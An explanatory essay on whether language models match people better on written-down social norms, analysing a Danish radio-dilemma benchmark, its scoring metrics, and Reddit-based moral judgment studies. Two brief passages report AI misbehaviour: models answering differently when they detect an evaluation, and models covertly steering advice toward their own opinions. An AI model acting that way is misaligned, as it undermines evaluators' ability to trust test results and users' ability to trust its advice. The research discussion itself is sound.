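# Do language models track social norms better where the norms are written down?

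## What it means for a norm to be written down

A social norm is a group's shared expectation about how to behave in a situation, which people uphold by approving and disapproving of one another's conduct. Some social norms are also written down as rules in statutes, leases or housing association bylaws, while others exist only as custom. Language models learn mostly from text, so one might expect them to know the written norms better. In *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment*, Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues (2026) found that models agreed with a Danish panel more on neighbour and shared-living conflicts than on most other topics. This gives the idea some support, though they did not test whether written rules were the reason.

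Ryhaven, a housing section in the Danish city of Aarhus, has both written and unwritten norms. Under Østjysk Bolig's *House rules for Ryhaven*, residents should lower the volume between 11 p.m. and 8 a.m. every day, and a resident who keeps breaking the rules can receive a written warning and eventually lose the tenancy. The same rules allow a visitor with a pet to stay for at most seven consecutive days but set no limit for a visitor without one, so only custom determines how long a friend without a pet may stay.

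Some buildings have written rules about how long guests can stay. Housing Foundation's *House Rules* (2024) for student housing in Copenhagen limit guests to one week. So whether the guest norm counts as "written down" depends on the building.

### Two kinds of expectation

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, builds social norms out of two kinds of belief. An empirical expectation is a belief about what people do: enough of them follow the rule in situations like this one. A normative expectation is a belief about what people think one ought to do: enough of them expect me to follow the rule, and some may punish me if I don't. In her formal definition, a behavioural rule R is a social norm in a population P, for situations of type S, if a sufficiently large part of P meets two conditions:

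- Contingency: the person knows that R exists and applies to situations of type S.
- Conditional preference: the person prefers to follow R in those situations, provided that she believes (a) that enough of P follow R and (b) that enough of P expect her to follow it, with or without the threat of sanctions.

The situation S has to be one of mixed motives, in which interests conflict but everyone can gain from cooperating. For example, a house guest saves the price of a hotel while her host loses the use of the living room, and both would like to stay friends. She leaves after a few days because she believes that guests generally do and that her host thinks she should. If she came to believe that everyone in town stays for a month and that no host minds, she would no longer prefer to leave so soon.

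Bicchieri reserves the term "social norm" for informal norms, as opposed to codified ones such as laws. Under a strict reading, no social norm can be codified, so we couldn't ask whether models track codified social norms better. But her two expectations work just as well without that restriction. For example, residents of Ryhaven may expect one another to be quiet at night, and the housing section has also made this a rule.

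The restriction does guard against the real mistake of inferring a social norm from a written rule. Bicchieri describes a culture that has laws against bribing officials, and where many people personally condemn bribery, but where it is still widespread and tolerated. Despite the law, this culture has no working social norm against bribery, because people lack the empirical expectation that others will refrain from it.

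### Codified, documented, stated

People who call a norm "written down" may mean that it is codified, documented or stated. A norm is codified if a parliament, landlord, tenants' meeting or other body has enacted it as a written rule. It is documented if a lot of text discusses or illustrates it, whether or not it is codified. It is stated if the prompt, the text a model is answering, puts it in words. The opposite of a codified norm is a tacit one, which people follow and enforce without an enacted rule, and often without being able to say what it is.

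Tacit norms can still appear in print. In its leaflet *Non-profit housing for everyone* (2015), BL, the federation of Danish non-profit housing organisations, warns newcomers about unwritten rules. BL writes that Danes often cannot answer questions about these rules: "They know the rules, but they never, or only rarely, think about them." It then describes one of them, which is that Danes usually agree on a time in advance rather than pay surprise visits. No tenants' meeting enacted this norm, and it remains tacit, but it is in the training data of any model trained on the leaflet.

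Queueing is the clearest case of a norm with a large literature and hardly any legislation. The legal scholar David Fagundes (2017), in *The Social Norms of Waiting in Line*, describes complex unwritten rules, with exceptions, that keep queues stable among strangers without legal enforcement. His bibliography includes a 1969 sociology paper on "queue culture", etiquette guides, and a BBC magazine piece on whether queueing is really the British way. One exception to the lack of legislation is the Washington State Legislature's *Ferry queues*, which makes it a traffic infraction to drive ahead of another vehicle waiting for a state ferry and requires the offender to go to the end of the line. The Washington State Patrol's *Washington State Ferry Line Cutting* (2021) put the ticket at $139.

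Ryhaven is the reverse case. Its house rules forbid residents to lean out of first-floor windows, out of consideration for the neighbours, except for practical tasks such as cleaning the glass. This is an enacted rule backed by a sanction, but there is probably very little text about it outside the housing section's website and an English translation.

Whether a norm is stated depends on who is asking, so the three properties are easiest to compare using questions someone might ask a model.

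| Question to a model | Codified? | Documented? | Stated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man stepped in front of me at the bakery. Should I say something? | No | Yes | No |
| My neighbour in Ryhaven plays loud music at midnight. What should I do? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Our house rules forbid leaning out of first-floor windows. May I lean out to chat with a friend? | Yes | Hardly | Yes |
| My host in Ryhaven likes guests to leave after three days. May I stay a week? | No | Yes | Yes |

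If a study compared only the first two questions, we could not be very confident that a difference came from one norm being written down, because people probably write about noisy neighbours and queue-jumpers in different amounts and ways.

### Norms that resist wording

Some norms are hard to write down in any of these senses. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, call a norm explicit if people can articulate it as a rule in standard language that the whole community shares, and implicit if they cannot. Their standard example of an implicit norm is how close to stand to someone in conversation. Members of one culture will mostly agree that someone is standing too close, but when asked for the rule, they give different distances or hold out a hand to show the gap. Tipping is similar. In many countries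 leaving nothing is plainly wrong, but the right amount varies with the restaurant, the service and the place, and few people could give a formula.

Laws and proverbs are both explicit norms, but proverbs have "no institutional existence", as Leibo and colleagues put it, so no court decides who has violated one. The guest norm has its own proverb. WIST, an online collection of quotations, gives Benjamin Franklin's version from the 1736 *Poor Richard*, "Fish and Visitors stink in 3 days", and notes that Franklin took it from older sources. The proverb gives a number of days, which Ryhaven's house rules do not, but it is a poor guide to any actual visit. Three days is a long stay for a colleague but rather short for a grandmother who has flown in from Canada. Leibo and colleagues point out that a proverb must be short enough to remember and so cannot hold the detail that real situations need.

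Tacit norms can therefore be explicit, like the one about surprise visits, or implicit, like conversational distance. Every codified norm is explicit, at least on its face, because enacting a rule requires putting it into words. But codified norms often have an implicit core. Ryhaven's rules call for "special consideration" at night and give no decibel limit, so residents still have to judge when music is too loud.

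### How a model learns from text

A model's training begins with pretraining. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or part of a word. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token that really came next becomes a little more probable. For a text of tokens x₁ to x_T, training pushes down the sum

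−Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}).

After pretraining, developers train the model further on example answers and on judgments, by people or other models, of which answers are better. This changes the weights again, and can change how the model handles norms in ways that depend on who wrote the examples and who judged the answers. A norm stated in a prompt becomes part of the model's context and influences that one conversation without changing the weights. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, compare context to temporary programming and consider training that alters the weights a much more robust way to get a desired behaviour.

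The sum above has no term for whether a norm has been enacted. In pretraining, a clause in a tenancy act and a forum complaint about a brother-in-law sleeping on the sofa are both tokens to predict. Codification can affect what a model learns in pretraining only through the text it brings about, including the rule itself, guides that explain it, landlords' letters that quote it, and online arguments that cite it. That could be a great deal of text, in unusually uniform wording. Custom has no comparable source of text, and writers tend to leave out what everyone takes for granted, a tendency known as reporting bias.

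### Predicting, advising, behaving

A model that has learned a norm can use it in different ways, and "agreement with people" means something different for each. Suppose a guest has been on her host's sofa in Aarhus for nine days. A researcher can test the model's predictions by asking it what share of Danes would find this too long and comparing the answer with a survey. To test its advice, the researcher can compare what it tells the host to do with what a group of Danes would recommend. If the guest has an AI agent that writes her emails, the researcher can test its behaviour by checking whether it asks the host for another fortnight.

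A model that succeeds at one task may fail at another. For example, it could predict the survey perfectly and still advise the host by some other standard. *Advising or Convincing* (2026) argues that language models covertly steer advice toward their own opinions, and its test questions include fifty on everyday etiquette, such as whether an adults-only wedding is acceptable. Kostiuk and colleagues note that most existing tests use multiple-choice questions or ratings of ready-made statements. They collected free-form advice, which is closer to what users ask for and harder to score.

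People misjudge each other, which also complicates prediction. Bicchieri cites a study from the early 1970s in which all the Oregon landlords interviewed said they would rent to an unmarried couple, but estimated that only half of other landlords would. A model that had learned what landlords believed about each other would have got the norm wrong, despite having good textual evidence for its answer.

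### The codification hypothesis

The codification hypothesis is the claim that models agree with people more in a domain because its norms are codified. It is a causal claim, and a correlation between written rules and high agreement would not establish it. Enacted rules might, for instance, bring people's own opinions closer together, which would make them easier to agree with even for a model that had never learned the rule. For the hypothesis to hold in the form that makes it interesting, four things must be true:

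1. People follow the written rule, or at least judge one another by it.
2. Text contains the rule, often enough and consistently enough to learn from.
3. The model has learned it.
4. The model applies it to particular cases as people do.

Each of these can fail while the others hold. Leibo and colleagues imagine a road with a posted limit of 65 miles per hour where everyone customarily drives at 75. A model that recommends 65 there has learned the law, but its answer differs from what most drivers do, so codification makes agreement worse.

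Danish rules about noise at night are similar but not identical. BL's leaflet rules out loud music after 10 p.m., the Housing Foundation wants noise kept to a minimum from 10 p.m. to 10 a.m., and Ryhaven's quiet hours run from 11 p.m. to 8 a.m. A model could easily learn the general pattern from such documents but be unable to give the hours for any one building. The pattern is probably enough for most questions about neighbours. For the rule about windows, though, the general pattern (people may lean out of their own windows) gives the wrong answer. Models learn from repetition, and Leibo and colleagues single out rare exceptions as hard to absorb into the weights.

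Application may be the hardest of the four to check. The Housing Foundation allows guests for a week and asks residents of shared apartments to get their flatmates' approval first, but three sentences later it bans guests in shared apartments. Residents presumably settle on a workable reading, and a model that had memorized the text would still have to guess which one. In the same document, the foundation asks residents to settle disputes among themselves where possible before complaining in writing. A model could state the rules about noise and guests correctly and still send every annoyed tenant straight to the landlord, which many neighbours would think unfriendly.

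Testing the guest norm in two places would be cleaner than comparing noise with queues, because the topic would stay fixed while codification varied. Researchers could ask residents and models the same question about a friend staying on the sofa, once for Ryhaven and once for a Copenhagen building with the one-week rule, with and without the rule in the prompt. If models agreed with residents no better in Copenhagen, the enacted rule would have added nothing to what the models had already learned about guests.

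## The Danish advice-programme study and its results by topic

Kostiuk and colleagues at Aarhus University let the topic vary. They collected 3,023 dilemmas from 347 episodes of *Sara og Monopolet*, a popular Danish programme in which three guests discuss problems sent in by listeners, and measured how closely language models' advice matched the guests' advice. They published the paper in May 2026 and revised it in October.

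The dilemmas are rarely easy. A man wonders whether he may ask his wife to take off the headphones she wears on the family sofa, in the garden and during films, sometimes with nothing playing. A part-time worker at an art museum keeps getting the dull tasks, while the boss gives the good ones to a colleague whose bikini pictures he comments on. Someone in their early thirties got a document from their father for Christmas and is expected to sign away an inheritance in favour of two small half-siblings. All three ask what they should do, although Danish law covers inheritance and employment in detail and does not cover headphones.

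### From a broadcast to a list of solutions

The study took the guests' advice from recordings of the programme rather than from a questionnaire. A speech recognition model tuned for Danish transcribed the episodes. Language models then found the passage where each dilemma came up, rewrote the dilemma as a short first-person message, and listed the solutions the guests discussed. Each solution has a stance, depending on whether the guests advised for or against it.

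The models under test received only the message, which ended with a request for advice. The team left out anything that might suggest an evaluation, since earlier research had found that models can answer differently when they detect one. The team set no limit on answer length. The pipeline then split these answers, too, into solutions with stances, reduced them to short action phrases, and used a language model to check whether each phrase had a counterpart in the other list.

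Suppose a listener's upstairs neighbour practises the drums. The guests advise her to talk to him and advise against going to the landlord. A model suggests talking to him, going to the landlord and buying earplugs. The guests also mention two of the model's three solutions, talking and going to the landlord, but they take the same stance as the model only on talking.

### The two metrics

Let m be the number of solutions in the model's answer, p the number in the panel's, k the number of matches between them, and a the number of matches with the same stance. Kostiuk and colleagues define two scores for each dilemma:

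- Stated agreement accuracy = a / (m + p)
- Explicit agreement accuracy = a / k

Stated agreement depends on how much of what the two sides proposed was common to both. "Stated" here does not refer to stating a norm in a prompt. Explicit agreement excludes unmatched solutions and depends only on how often the two sides took the same stance on an action they both mentioned. The headline score is the plain average of the two measures.

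If a model offers 10 solutions and the panel offers 8, and 3 of the 4 matches have the same stance, stated agreement is 3/18 = 0.167 and explicit agreement is 3/4 = 0.75. Their average is 0.458. The table shows other cases.

| Model's solutions | Panel's solutions | Matches | Same stance | Stated | Explicit | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 0.167 | 0.750 | 0.458 |
| 20 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 0.107 | 0.750 | 0.429 |
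| 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.750 |
| 16 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0.333 | 1.000 | 0.667 |
| 10 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.056 | 1.000 | 0.528 |

In the second row, the model's list is twice as long but shares no more solutions with the panel's, and its score drops. In the third row, the model proposes exactly what the panel proposes, matched one to one, but it averages only 0.75 because each shared solution appears once in a and twice in m + p. With one-to-one matching, 0.75 is therefore the highest possible score, and a model with a longer list than the panel's always scores lower.

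In the last row, the model and the panel share only one suggestion out of eighteen, yet the score is higher than in the first row, where they agreed on three. This is because one disputed action lowers the score more than several missed ones. A model can therefore score fairly well by making one safe suggestion that the guests also made, such as "talk to her about it", and avoiding anything else they discussed.

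A model can also count as agreeing with the panel without choosing an option. One dilemma comes from a pregnant woman who disagrees with her boyfriend about where to spend Christmas Eve. Her parents are divorced and each has a new partner, while his are still together. She wants to rotate between the three households, but he objects that her side would get two years out of three. GPT-5 suggests alternating between the two sides, rotating between the three households, or staying at home and inviting people in turn. It recommends each option under a different condition, so it hardly takes a side. If the pipeline records all three as advised, GPT-5 agrees with the panel whichever one the panel prefers.

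### How the models scored

The team tested six models in February and March 2026 and reported averages with 95% confidence intervals for five of them. It calculated the intervals by rescoring the models on 10,000 random resamples of the dilemmas.

| Model | Average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 (24B) | 0.568 | 0.559–0.576 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.522 | 0.513–0.530 |
| GPT-5 | 0.521 | 0.513–0.529 |
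| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.516 | 0.506–0.525 |
| Odin Large | 0.484 | 0.475–0.493 |

Mistral Small, an open-weight model with 24 billion parameters, came first by 0.046, and the next three models were statistically indistinguishable. The sixth model, Mistral Large, did worse than Mistral Small.

These results do not show that Mistral Small knows Danish norms best, because stated agreement penalises long lists, as the table shows. Mistral Small wrote shorter answers than Mistral Large and used vaguer language ("you could consider"), while the larger model tended towards long lists of commands. Kostiuk and colleagues found no effect of verbosity on the results, but they tested this only for explicit agreement, whose formula does not include answer length. They similarly think that short, general recommendations align better with the panel's, and that larger models diverge in the details while often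 sharing the panel's underlying intent. They also suggest that Mistral Small may offer more solutions per dilemma than the other models, because it uses more modal verbs. That fits less well with an explanation based on the length penalty.

The sample answers about Christmas suggest that the score has little to do with other aspects of quality. Mistral Small confuses the parties and proposes alternating between "my family" and the family of the listener's boyfriend. Mistral Large draws up a calendar that starts in 2024 for a baby due in May 2019. These errors may not change any of the matches.

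Odin Large, the only model from a Danish company (Ordbogen AI), came last. Its low score is weak evidence about the value of Danish training data, because a Danish company's model may not have been trained mostly on Danish text. In its answer about Christmas, Odin Large switches to Chinese in the middle of a Danish sentence, for the word "imbalance".

### How far to trust the pipeline

Errors can enter at every step from recording to scoring. The guests laugh, interrupt one another and talk at the same time, which makes their speech hard for a model to transcribe. The team checked five random ten-minute stretches of transcript against the audio and found the quality acceptable, but did not validate the transcription on a large scale.

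For the next step, two annotators judged whether the pipeline had found the part of the transcript that introduced a given dilemma. Each of them judged 150 samples, with 25 in common so that the team could compare their judgments. They found the dilemma in 240 samples and did not find it in the other 60, and the team compared these judgments with the pipeline's own labels. The annotators' agreement with each other came to a Cohen's kappa of 0.752. Kappa corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

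κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of cases on which they agreed and p_e is the share expected by chance. If four out of five of the shared samples contained the dilemma, as in the whole set, chance alone would give agreement on 68% of them, and a kappa of about 0.75 corresponds to agreement on 23 of the 25. This is good, though 25 samples are not many.

Two Danish annotators also compared the rewritten dilemmas with the original discussions. They looked for important information that GPT-5 mini, which did the rewriting, had left out, misrepresented or invented. A misread pronoun, for example, could reverse the roles in a dilemma. If a neighbour's drumming bothered a listener, but the rewritten message had the listener drumming and the neighbour complaining, the models and the guests would be advising on different problems.

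All this concerns the parts of the pipeline, and Kostiuk and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether its final scores correlate with human judgments of agreement. No group of Danes rated how similar the panel's advice was to GPT-5's, so it is unclear whether a listener would notice a difference of 0.05. The researchers also did not compare the pipeline with the simpler method of asking one language model to judge the similarity directly. Gemma 3 was both a matcher and one of the models under test, which might have helped it a little.

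The panel also has limits as a standard. The producers choose dilemmas that make good radio, and guests may keep unpopular opinions to themselves in public, so the advice probably leans towards what is socially acceptable. Developers also train chatbots to be socially acceptable. Some of the agreement may therefore come from shared caution, and might shrink if the guests advised in private.

### Five topics with higher agreement

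To compare topics, the team used a topic model, a statistical method that finds recurring themes in a collection of texts and estimates how strongly each text belongs to each theme. A dilemma can belong to several topics at once. A complaint about a flatmate who watches television until two in the morning might count partly towards shared living and partly towards sleep. The score of topic t is a weighted average over all dilemmas d,

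score(t) = Σ w(d,t) · s(d) / Σ w(d,t),

where s(d) is the model's average score on the dilemma and w(d,t) is the strength of the topic in it. If a topic consisted of two dilemmas, one with a score of 0.7 and a weight of 0.9 and the other with a score of 0.5 and a weight of 0.3, its score would be 0.65.

Agreement was consistently higher on five topics: sleep conflicts, neighbour nuisances, shared living conflicts, name changes and plant-based diets. Kostiuk and colleagues found no substantially higher or lower agreement on any other topic. They show the topic scores in a chart, and in their discussion they suggest no cause for the differences.

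The models ranked in much the same order from topic to topic, and models from different companies did well on the same topics, so one company's fine-tuning is unlikely to have produced the pattern. The more likely cause is something the models share, such as similar training text, or something in the dilemmas, the panel or the scoring.

The differences between topics could be due to chance. The paper tests for significant differences between models, but not between topics. With all 3,023 dilemmas, the interval around a model's score extends about 0.0085 to either side. Intervals widen with the square root of the reduction in sample size, so for a topic with the equivalent of 100 dilemmas the figure would be nearly 0.05, as large as the gap between first and second place in the whole ranking. All the models score highest on the same topics, but this does not rule out chance, because they answered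 the same dilemmas and a topic that happened to contain unusually easy ones would raise every model's score.

### Danish rules on noise and neighbours

If the codification hypothesis explains the pattern, the five topics should be ones where Danes have written rules. Neighbour nuisances fit best, since Denmark's separate tenancy acts for private rentals and non-profit housing contain almost identical provisions on good order.

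Denmark's private tenancy act, published in the state's legislation database (Retsinformation, 2022), requires tenants to follow the property's general rules of order and landlords to ensure that good order prevails. It lists eleven kinds of conduct for which a tenant can face sanctions, from violence to neglect of the flat. Two concern noise. The more serious is "unacceptable" noise that is a considerable nuisance to others, which covers loud music, loud machines and noisy human behaviour. The milder is noisy behaviour that falls short of this but still bothers people. Two other entries make a similar distinction for pets, and the eleventh covers any other conduct that is a nuisance. Landlords and tenants cannot contract out of these provisions.

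A landlord has to start with a reminder. If the noise continues, the landlord can take the case to the rent tribunal, which can issue a warning or make the tenancy conditional, so that the tenant may lose the home after a further breach within a year. For non-profit housing, the act in Retsinformation (2019) also lets the affected neighbour demand that the landlord send the noisy tenant a reminder or bring a case within four weeks, not counting July. If the landlord does nothing, the neighbour can go to the residents' complaints board. Serious noise is a listed ground for a landlord to terminate a lease directly if the circumstances make it necessary for the tenant to move, but milder noise is not.

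House rules fill in the details. Lejerbo's *Husorden* (2021), a template from a large housing association, has a space for the date on which a residents' meeting adopted the rules, and applies them to tenants, their households and their guests. It describes a housing section as a small society whose members have different expectations of living there. This suggests that the residents' meeting has to settle some questions that custom leaves open, rather than only write down what everybody already thinks.

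Both statute and house rules cover noise between neighbours. They govern what the drummer upstairs may do and what the landlord must do about it. But the listener wants to know what she should do herself, such as whether to ring the drummer's doorbell, write a note, talk to the other neighbours first, or put up with the noise until he moves out. The acts give her a right to complain but leave her to judge whether complaining is wise.

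A model that knew the procedure well might even give advice that the panel would reject. *Reaktionsmuligheder over for uroskabende beboere*, a letter about disruptive residents from MBBL, the housing ministry at the time, sets out the steps from reminder to warning, conditional tenancy, termination and, in the worst cases, immediate cancellation of the lease. Lejerbo's *Vejledning til udarbejdelse af husorden*, a guide to drafting house rules, adds that the procedure starts again if, for example, a year passes between the first complaint and the second. Someone following these documents would complain early, in writing, and again as soon as the noise returns. A guest on an entertainment programme may well prefer to have coffee with the neighbour. The statutes don't show whether real neighbours use their legal rights or settle such things among themselves.

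The two acts also cover only landlords and tenants, so they do not apply when two owners of detached houses quarrel over a trampoline or a barking dog, though other rules may. Testing the hypothesis would require knowing which dilemmas came from tenants.

### Shared homes, names, sleep and food

Written law covers only peripheral aspects of shared living. Under the private tenancy act in Retsinformation, a tenant needs the landlord's consent to hand over any part of the home to someone outside the household, with certain exceptions for subletting. For example, the tenant may sublet up to half of the rooms under a written agreement, provided the flat has no more occupants than rooms. The tenant may also sublet the whole flat for up to two years during a temporary absence, for instance because of illness or studies.

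These rules determine who may live in the flat. Flatmates mostly argue about other things, such as dishes, heating, the shower, or a boyfriend who stays five nights a week and pays nothing. The law is most relevant to the boyfriend, since at some point he has arguably moved in. But the act does not specify how many nights are too many for the other flatmates, or whether he should contribute to groceries. Flatmates can make their own rules, and a cleaning rota adopted at a house meeting is a codified norm in the sense used here, although almost none of these rotas will appear in a training set.

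Denmark regulates names through the names act (*navneloven*). The act protects surnames with 2,000 bearers or fewer, so people without a connection to such a name generally cannot take it. Parents must name a child within six months and normally choose from lists of approved first names. This is more regulation than many countries have, and a model that has learned these rules could warn a listener that the surname she wants is unavailable. The harder dilemmas are probably the ones the act doesn't cover. For example, it permits a woman to drop her father's surname, but it doesn't address how to tell him if she is afraid of hurting him.

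Sleep conflicts do not fit the hypothesis unless they are noise complaints. Couples quarrel over snoring, bedtimes, open windows and separate bedrooms, and no Danish authority has enacted a rule about any of these. But house rules do protect sleep by setting quiet hours, and the topic model can assign a dilemma to several topics, so some of the sleep dilemmas may be about noisy neighbours. In that case, some of the same dilemmas would contribute to the high scores for both sleep and neighbours.

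Plant-based diets are the clearest misfit. No statute or bylaw requires an aunt to cook a separate dish for her vegan niece, or governs whether a vegan couple may serve their wedding guests a meatless dinner. These norms are documented, since people have written a great deal about such situations, but they are not codified.

| Topic | Enacted Danish rules | What the rules leave open | Fit with the hypothesis |
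|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour nuisances | Tenancy acts and house rules on noise, pets and good order | Whether and how to confront the neighbour | Good for tenants |
| Shared living conflicts | Limits on subletting and number of residents | Chores, costs, overnight guests | Partial |
| Name changes | Names act | Whether to change, and how to tell the family | Partial |
| Sleep conflicts | Quiet hours, if the noise comes from neighbours | Nearly everything between partners | Poor |
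| Plant-based diets | None | Everything | None |

On a generous reading, three of the five topics might count for the hypothesis. How strong this evidence is depends on how many of the topics that did not stand out are also codified. If a third of all topics had some written rules behind them, five topics drawn at random would include three or more codified ones about 21% of the time. If half of all topics had such rules, which is possible on a standard loose enough to count names and shared living as codified, this would happen half the time.

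Employment and inheritance are not among the five topics with high agreement, although one would expect them to be, since Danish legislation regulates both more heavily than surnames. The museum worker's dilemma concerns employment, and the reluctant heir's concerns inheritance. The topic model may have scattered such dilemmas across other themes, so their absence from the five counts only mildly against the hypothesis.

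### What the study would need to test the hypothesis

For a direct test, coders would need to record, ideally without seeing the scores, whether an enacted rule applies to each dilemma and whether it bears on the listener's own decision or only on somebody else's conduct. The second point matters because a neighbour dispute may involve a dozen legal provisions and still depend on tact. Coding individual dilemmas would be better than coding topics because it would allow a comparison between tenants and homeowners who complain about the same noise.

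The published topic scores average the two metrics, but reporting them separately would be more informative. If models had learned from written rules which actions people approve of, explicit agreement should rise, because the model and the panel would more often take the same stance on an action they both mention. If some topics have a short list of obvious remedies, the rise should be mainly in stated agreement, because both sides would keep naming the same few actions. For a snoring husband, the list might be earplugs, a doctor and a second bedroom, and for a vegan guest, asking in advance or bringing a dish. This second explanation is a guess, but it would cover sleep and diet as easily as neighbours, which the codification hypothesis does not.

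The number of solutions the panel proposes could also produce differences between topics. Suppose a model always offers ten solutions, which include everything the panel proposes, with the same stance. The model scores 0.643 if the panel proposes four solutions and 0.722 if it proposes eight. So if the panel made more suggestions about neighbours than about grief or infidelity, agreement would look higher for neighbours even if the model never contradicted the panel. Publishing the average number of solutions for each topic would show whether this happened.

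The most important omission is a human baseline for each topic. Kostiuk and colleagues designed the framework to compare any two responses, including those of two people, so they could give the dilemmas to a second group of Danes and score their advice against the panel's as they did the models'. Comparing the existing guests with one another would not easily provide this baseline, because they sit in the same studio and respond to one another. If the second group also agreed with the panel more about noisy neighbours than about other topics, the models' high scores on that topic might only reflect human consensus.

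## Human consensus as a rival explanation

Danes might agree with one another more about noisy neighbours than about love. A model would then match them more often on neighbours even if nobody had written down a rule about noise.

Suppose 90% of people share a verdict on a typical noise dispute, and 60% share one on a typical romantic dispute. A model that always gives the majority verdict will agree with a randomly chosen person 90% of the time on noise and 60% of the time on romance. The model tracks both norms equally well, and the gap of 30 percentage points arises entirely because people disagree more about romantic disputes.

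### Correcting for disagreement among people

Let c be the share of people who give the majority verdict on a yes-or-no question. A model's answer cannot match a random person's more often than c. This limit is called the noise ceiling. A human-to-human baseline measures something else, namely how often two random people agree. Either both belong to the majority or both belong to the minority, so the rate is

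h = c² + (1 − c)².

That gives 82% for noise and 52% for romance. A model can therefore beat the human baseline just by never taking the minority's side.

Real models sometimes get the majority wrong. If a model sides with the majority in a share q of cases, its agreement with a random person is

A = qc + (1 − q)(1 − c).

With q at 80% on both topics, the model scores 74% on noise and 56% on romance. Dividing each score by its ceiling looks like the obvious correction, but it gives 82% for noise and 93% for romance, as if the model understood romance better. The trouble is that a coin toss would already score 50% on either topic, which is most of the ceiling for romance. Measuring how far the model gets from the coin toss to the ceiling solves this:

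(A − 0.5) / (c − 0.5) = 2q − 1.

The ratio is 0.6 for both topics, as it should be. If models really knew codified norms better, q would be higher for those norms, and so would the ratio. The ratio is more sensitive to errors in A where people are divided. A two-point error changes it by 0.05 for noise and by 0.2 for romance.

Researchers can also ask a model the same question many times and compare its split of answers with people's. A model can then score perfectly on every topic, because it can split 60/40 where people do. But a model that always gives the majority verdict still misses by 1 − c, the share of people who disagree with the majority, and that share is much larger for romance than for noise.

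| | Noise | Romance |
|---|---|---|
| People who share the majority verdict | 90% | 60% |
| Two random people agree | 82% | 52% |
| Agreement with a random person, if the model always gives the majority verdict | 90% | 60% |
| Agreement with a random person, if the model answers in the same proportions as people | 82% | 52% |
| Difference from people's split, if the model always gives the majority verdict | 0.10 | 0.40 |
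| Difference from people's split, if the model answers in the same proportions as people | 0 | 0 |

A model that exactly reproduces the split in people's answers agrees with individuals less often than a model that always gives the majority answer, so the two measures favor different models.

These formulas do not apply directly to the Danish study because its score is not a yes-or-no verdict. The equivalent of h would be the score of a second group of Danes, measured against the radio panel.

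### What happens as consensus falls

Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, compared how answers split on 1,618 dilemmas from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and other users judge whether they were in the wrong. Each dilemma in their Moral Dilemma Dataset has a topic and, on average, 32 human judgments.

The team started with 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024. GPT-4o-mini retold each one without the forum's phrasing, and the team kept only the 7.2% that the same model never recognised as forum material in three checks. They did this because models may have memorised Reddit threads and because models tend to side with the narrator. On the original posts, models matched the commenters well when more than 90% of commenters supported the narrator, and much worse when more than 90% opposed them. On the retold posts, models matched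 the commenters about equally well in both cases.

Ten models from 2024 and early 2025 then judged each dilemma as many times as people had. Each model was scored by the absolute difference between the share of "acceptable" verdicts among people and the share among its own answers. The difference was about 0.25 for OpenAI's models and about 0.28 for Anthropic's. A "council" that pooled the answers of different models had the smallest difference, 0.22.

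The team also sorted the dilemmas into five groups of about 324 each by the size of the majority. Models came closest to people where at least 90% of people agreed. The difference grew as consensus fell, reaching about 0.3 for the council and 0.34 for OpenAI's models where the majority was below 60%.

A model that always gave the majority verdict would show the same pattern, and more steeply, so the pattern doesn't establish that models understand contested norms less well. Such a model would differ from people by about 0.05 in the most united group, 0.45 in the most divided one, and roughly 0.25 overall, which is what OpenAI's models scored. The real models did better than that in the most divided group because they varied their answers somewhat. When the team set the temperature to zero, which makes a model nearly always repeat its most likely answer, GPT-4o-mini's difference from people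 rose from 0.25 to 0.34. Much of the measured difference therefore reflects how consistently a model gives the same answer.

Russo and colleagues also got models to vary their verdicts more. They estimated how often people appeal to each of 60 values, such as autonomy or compassion, when they discuss a given topic. They then had models judge each dilemma repeatedly, with a different set of values drawn from these estimates each time. The average difference fell from 0.22 to 0.08, and in the most divided group from 0.31 to 0.05. The last figure is oddly low, because with 32 answers per dilemma, chance alone should leave a difference of about 0.07 on evenly split cases, even for a model with exactly the right underlying split. Still, the models could evidently produce the minority's verdict, though they mostly didn't without the extra prompting.

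### Models agree with each other where people agree

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, gave seven older models 10,826 posts from the same forum and asked them to choose one of the forum's five verdicts: the poster is at fault, the other party is, both are, neither is, or there is too little information. The forum's official verdict, taken from the top-rated comment, was that only the other party was at fault in 76.4% of cases, so a model that always gave this verdict would match the forum at that rate.

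The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as Cohen's kappa does but works for any number of raters. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. GPT-4 came closest to the forum, with an alpha of only 0.34. Its alpha with itself across repeated runs was 0.85, so inconsistency between runs was not the main reason for the disagreement.

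The more of the seven models blamed the poster, the larger the share of commenters who did so too, with the steepest rise between three and five models. The same held for clearing the poster. So models tended to agree with one another on the cases where people agreed. Models from different companies may have done well on the same Danish topics because those topics contain more one-sided dilemmas.

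### Errors that consensus does not explain

Models also disagree with people on cases that people find clear. Li, Kang and De Bie (2025), in *Human-AI Moral Judgment Congruence on Real-World Scenarios*, took 847 top-rated posts from the forum, left out contested ones, and asked five newer models whether the poster was at fault. The majority of models cleared 36.0% of the posters the forum had blamed, but blamed only 9.9% of those it had cleared. OpenAI's o4-mini was the most lenient and agreed with barely half of the forum's guilty verdicts. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the forum's guilty and not-guilty verdicts at about the same rate.

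Disagreement among people can't explain much of this, because the contested cases had been removed. The narrator's point of view may explain some of it, since the models read first-person posts and Russo and colleagues found that neutral retellings removed most of the bias. Not all models are lenient, however. Sachdeva and van Nuenen found that Llama 2 blamed the poster alone in 79.2% of cases, compared with 17% for the forum.

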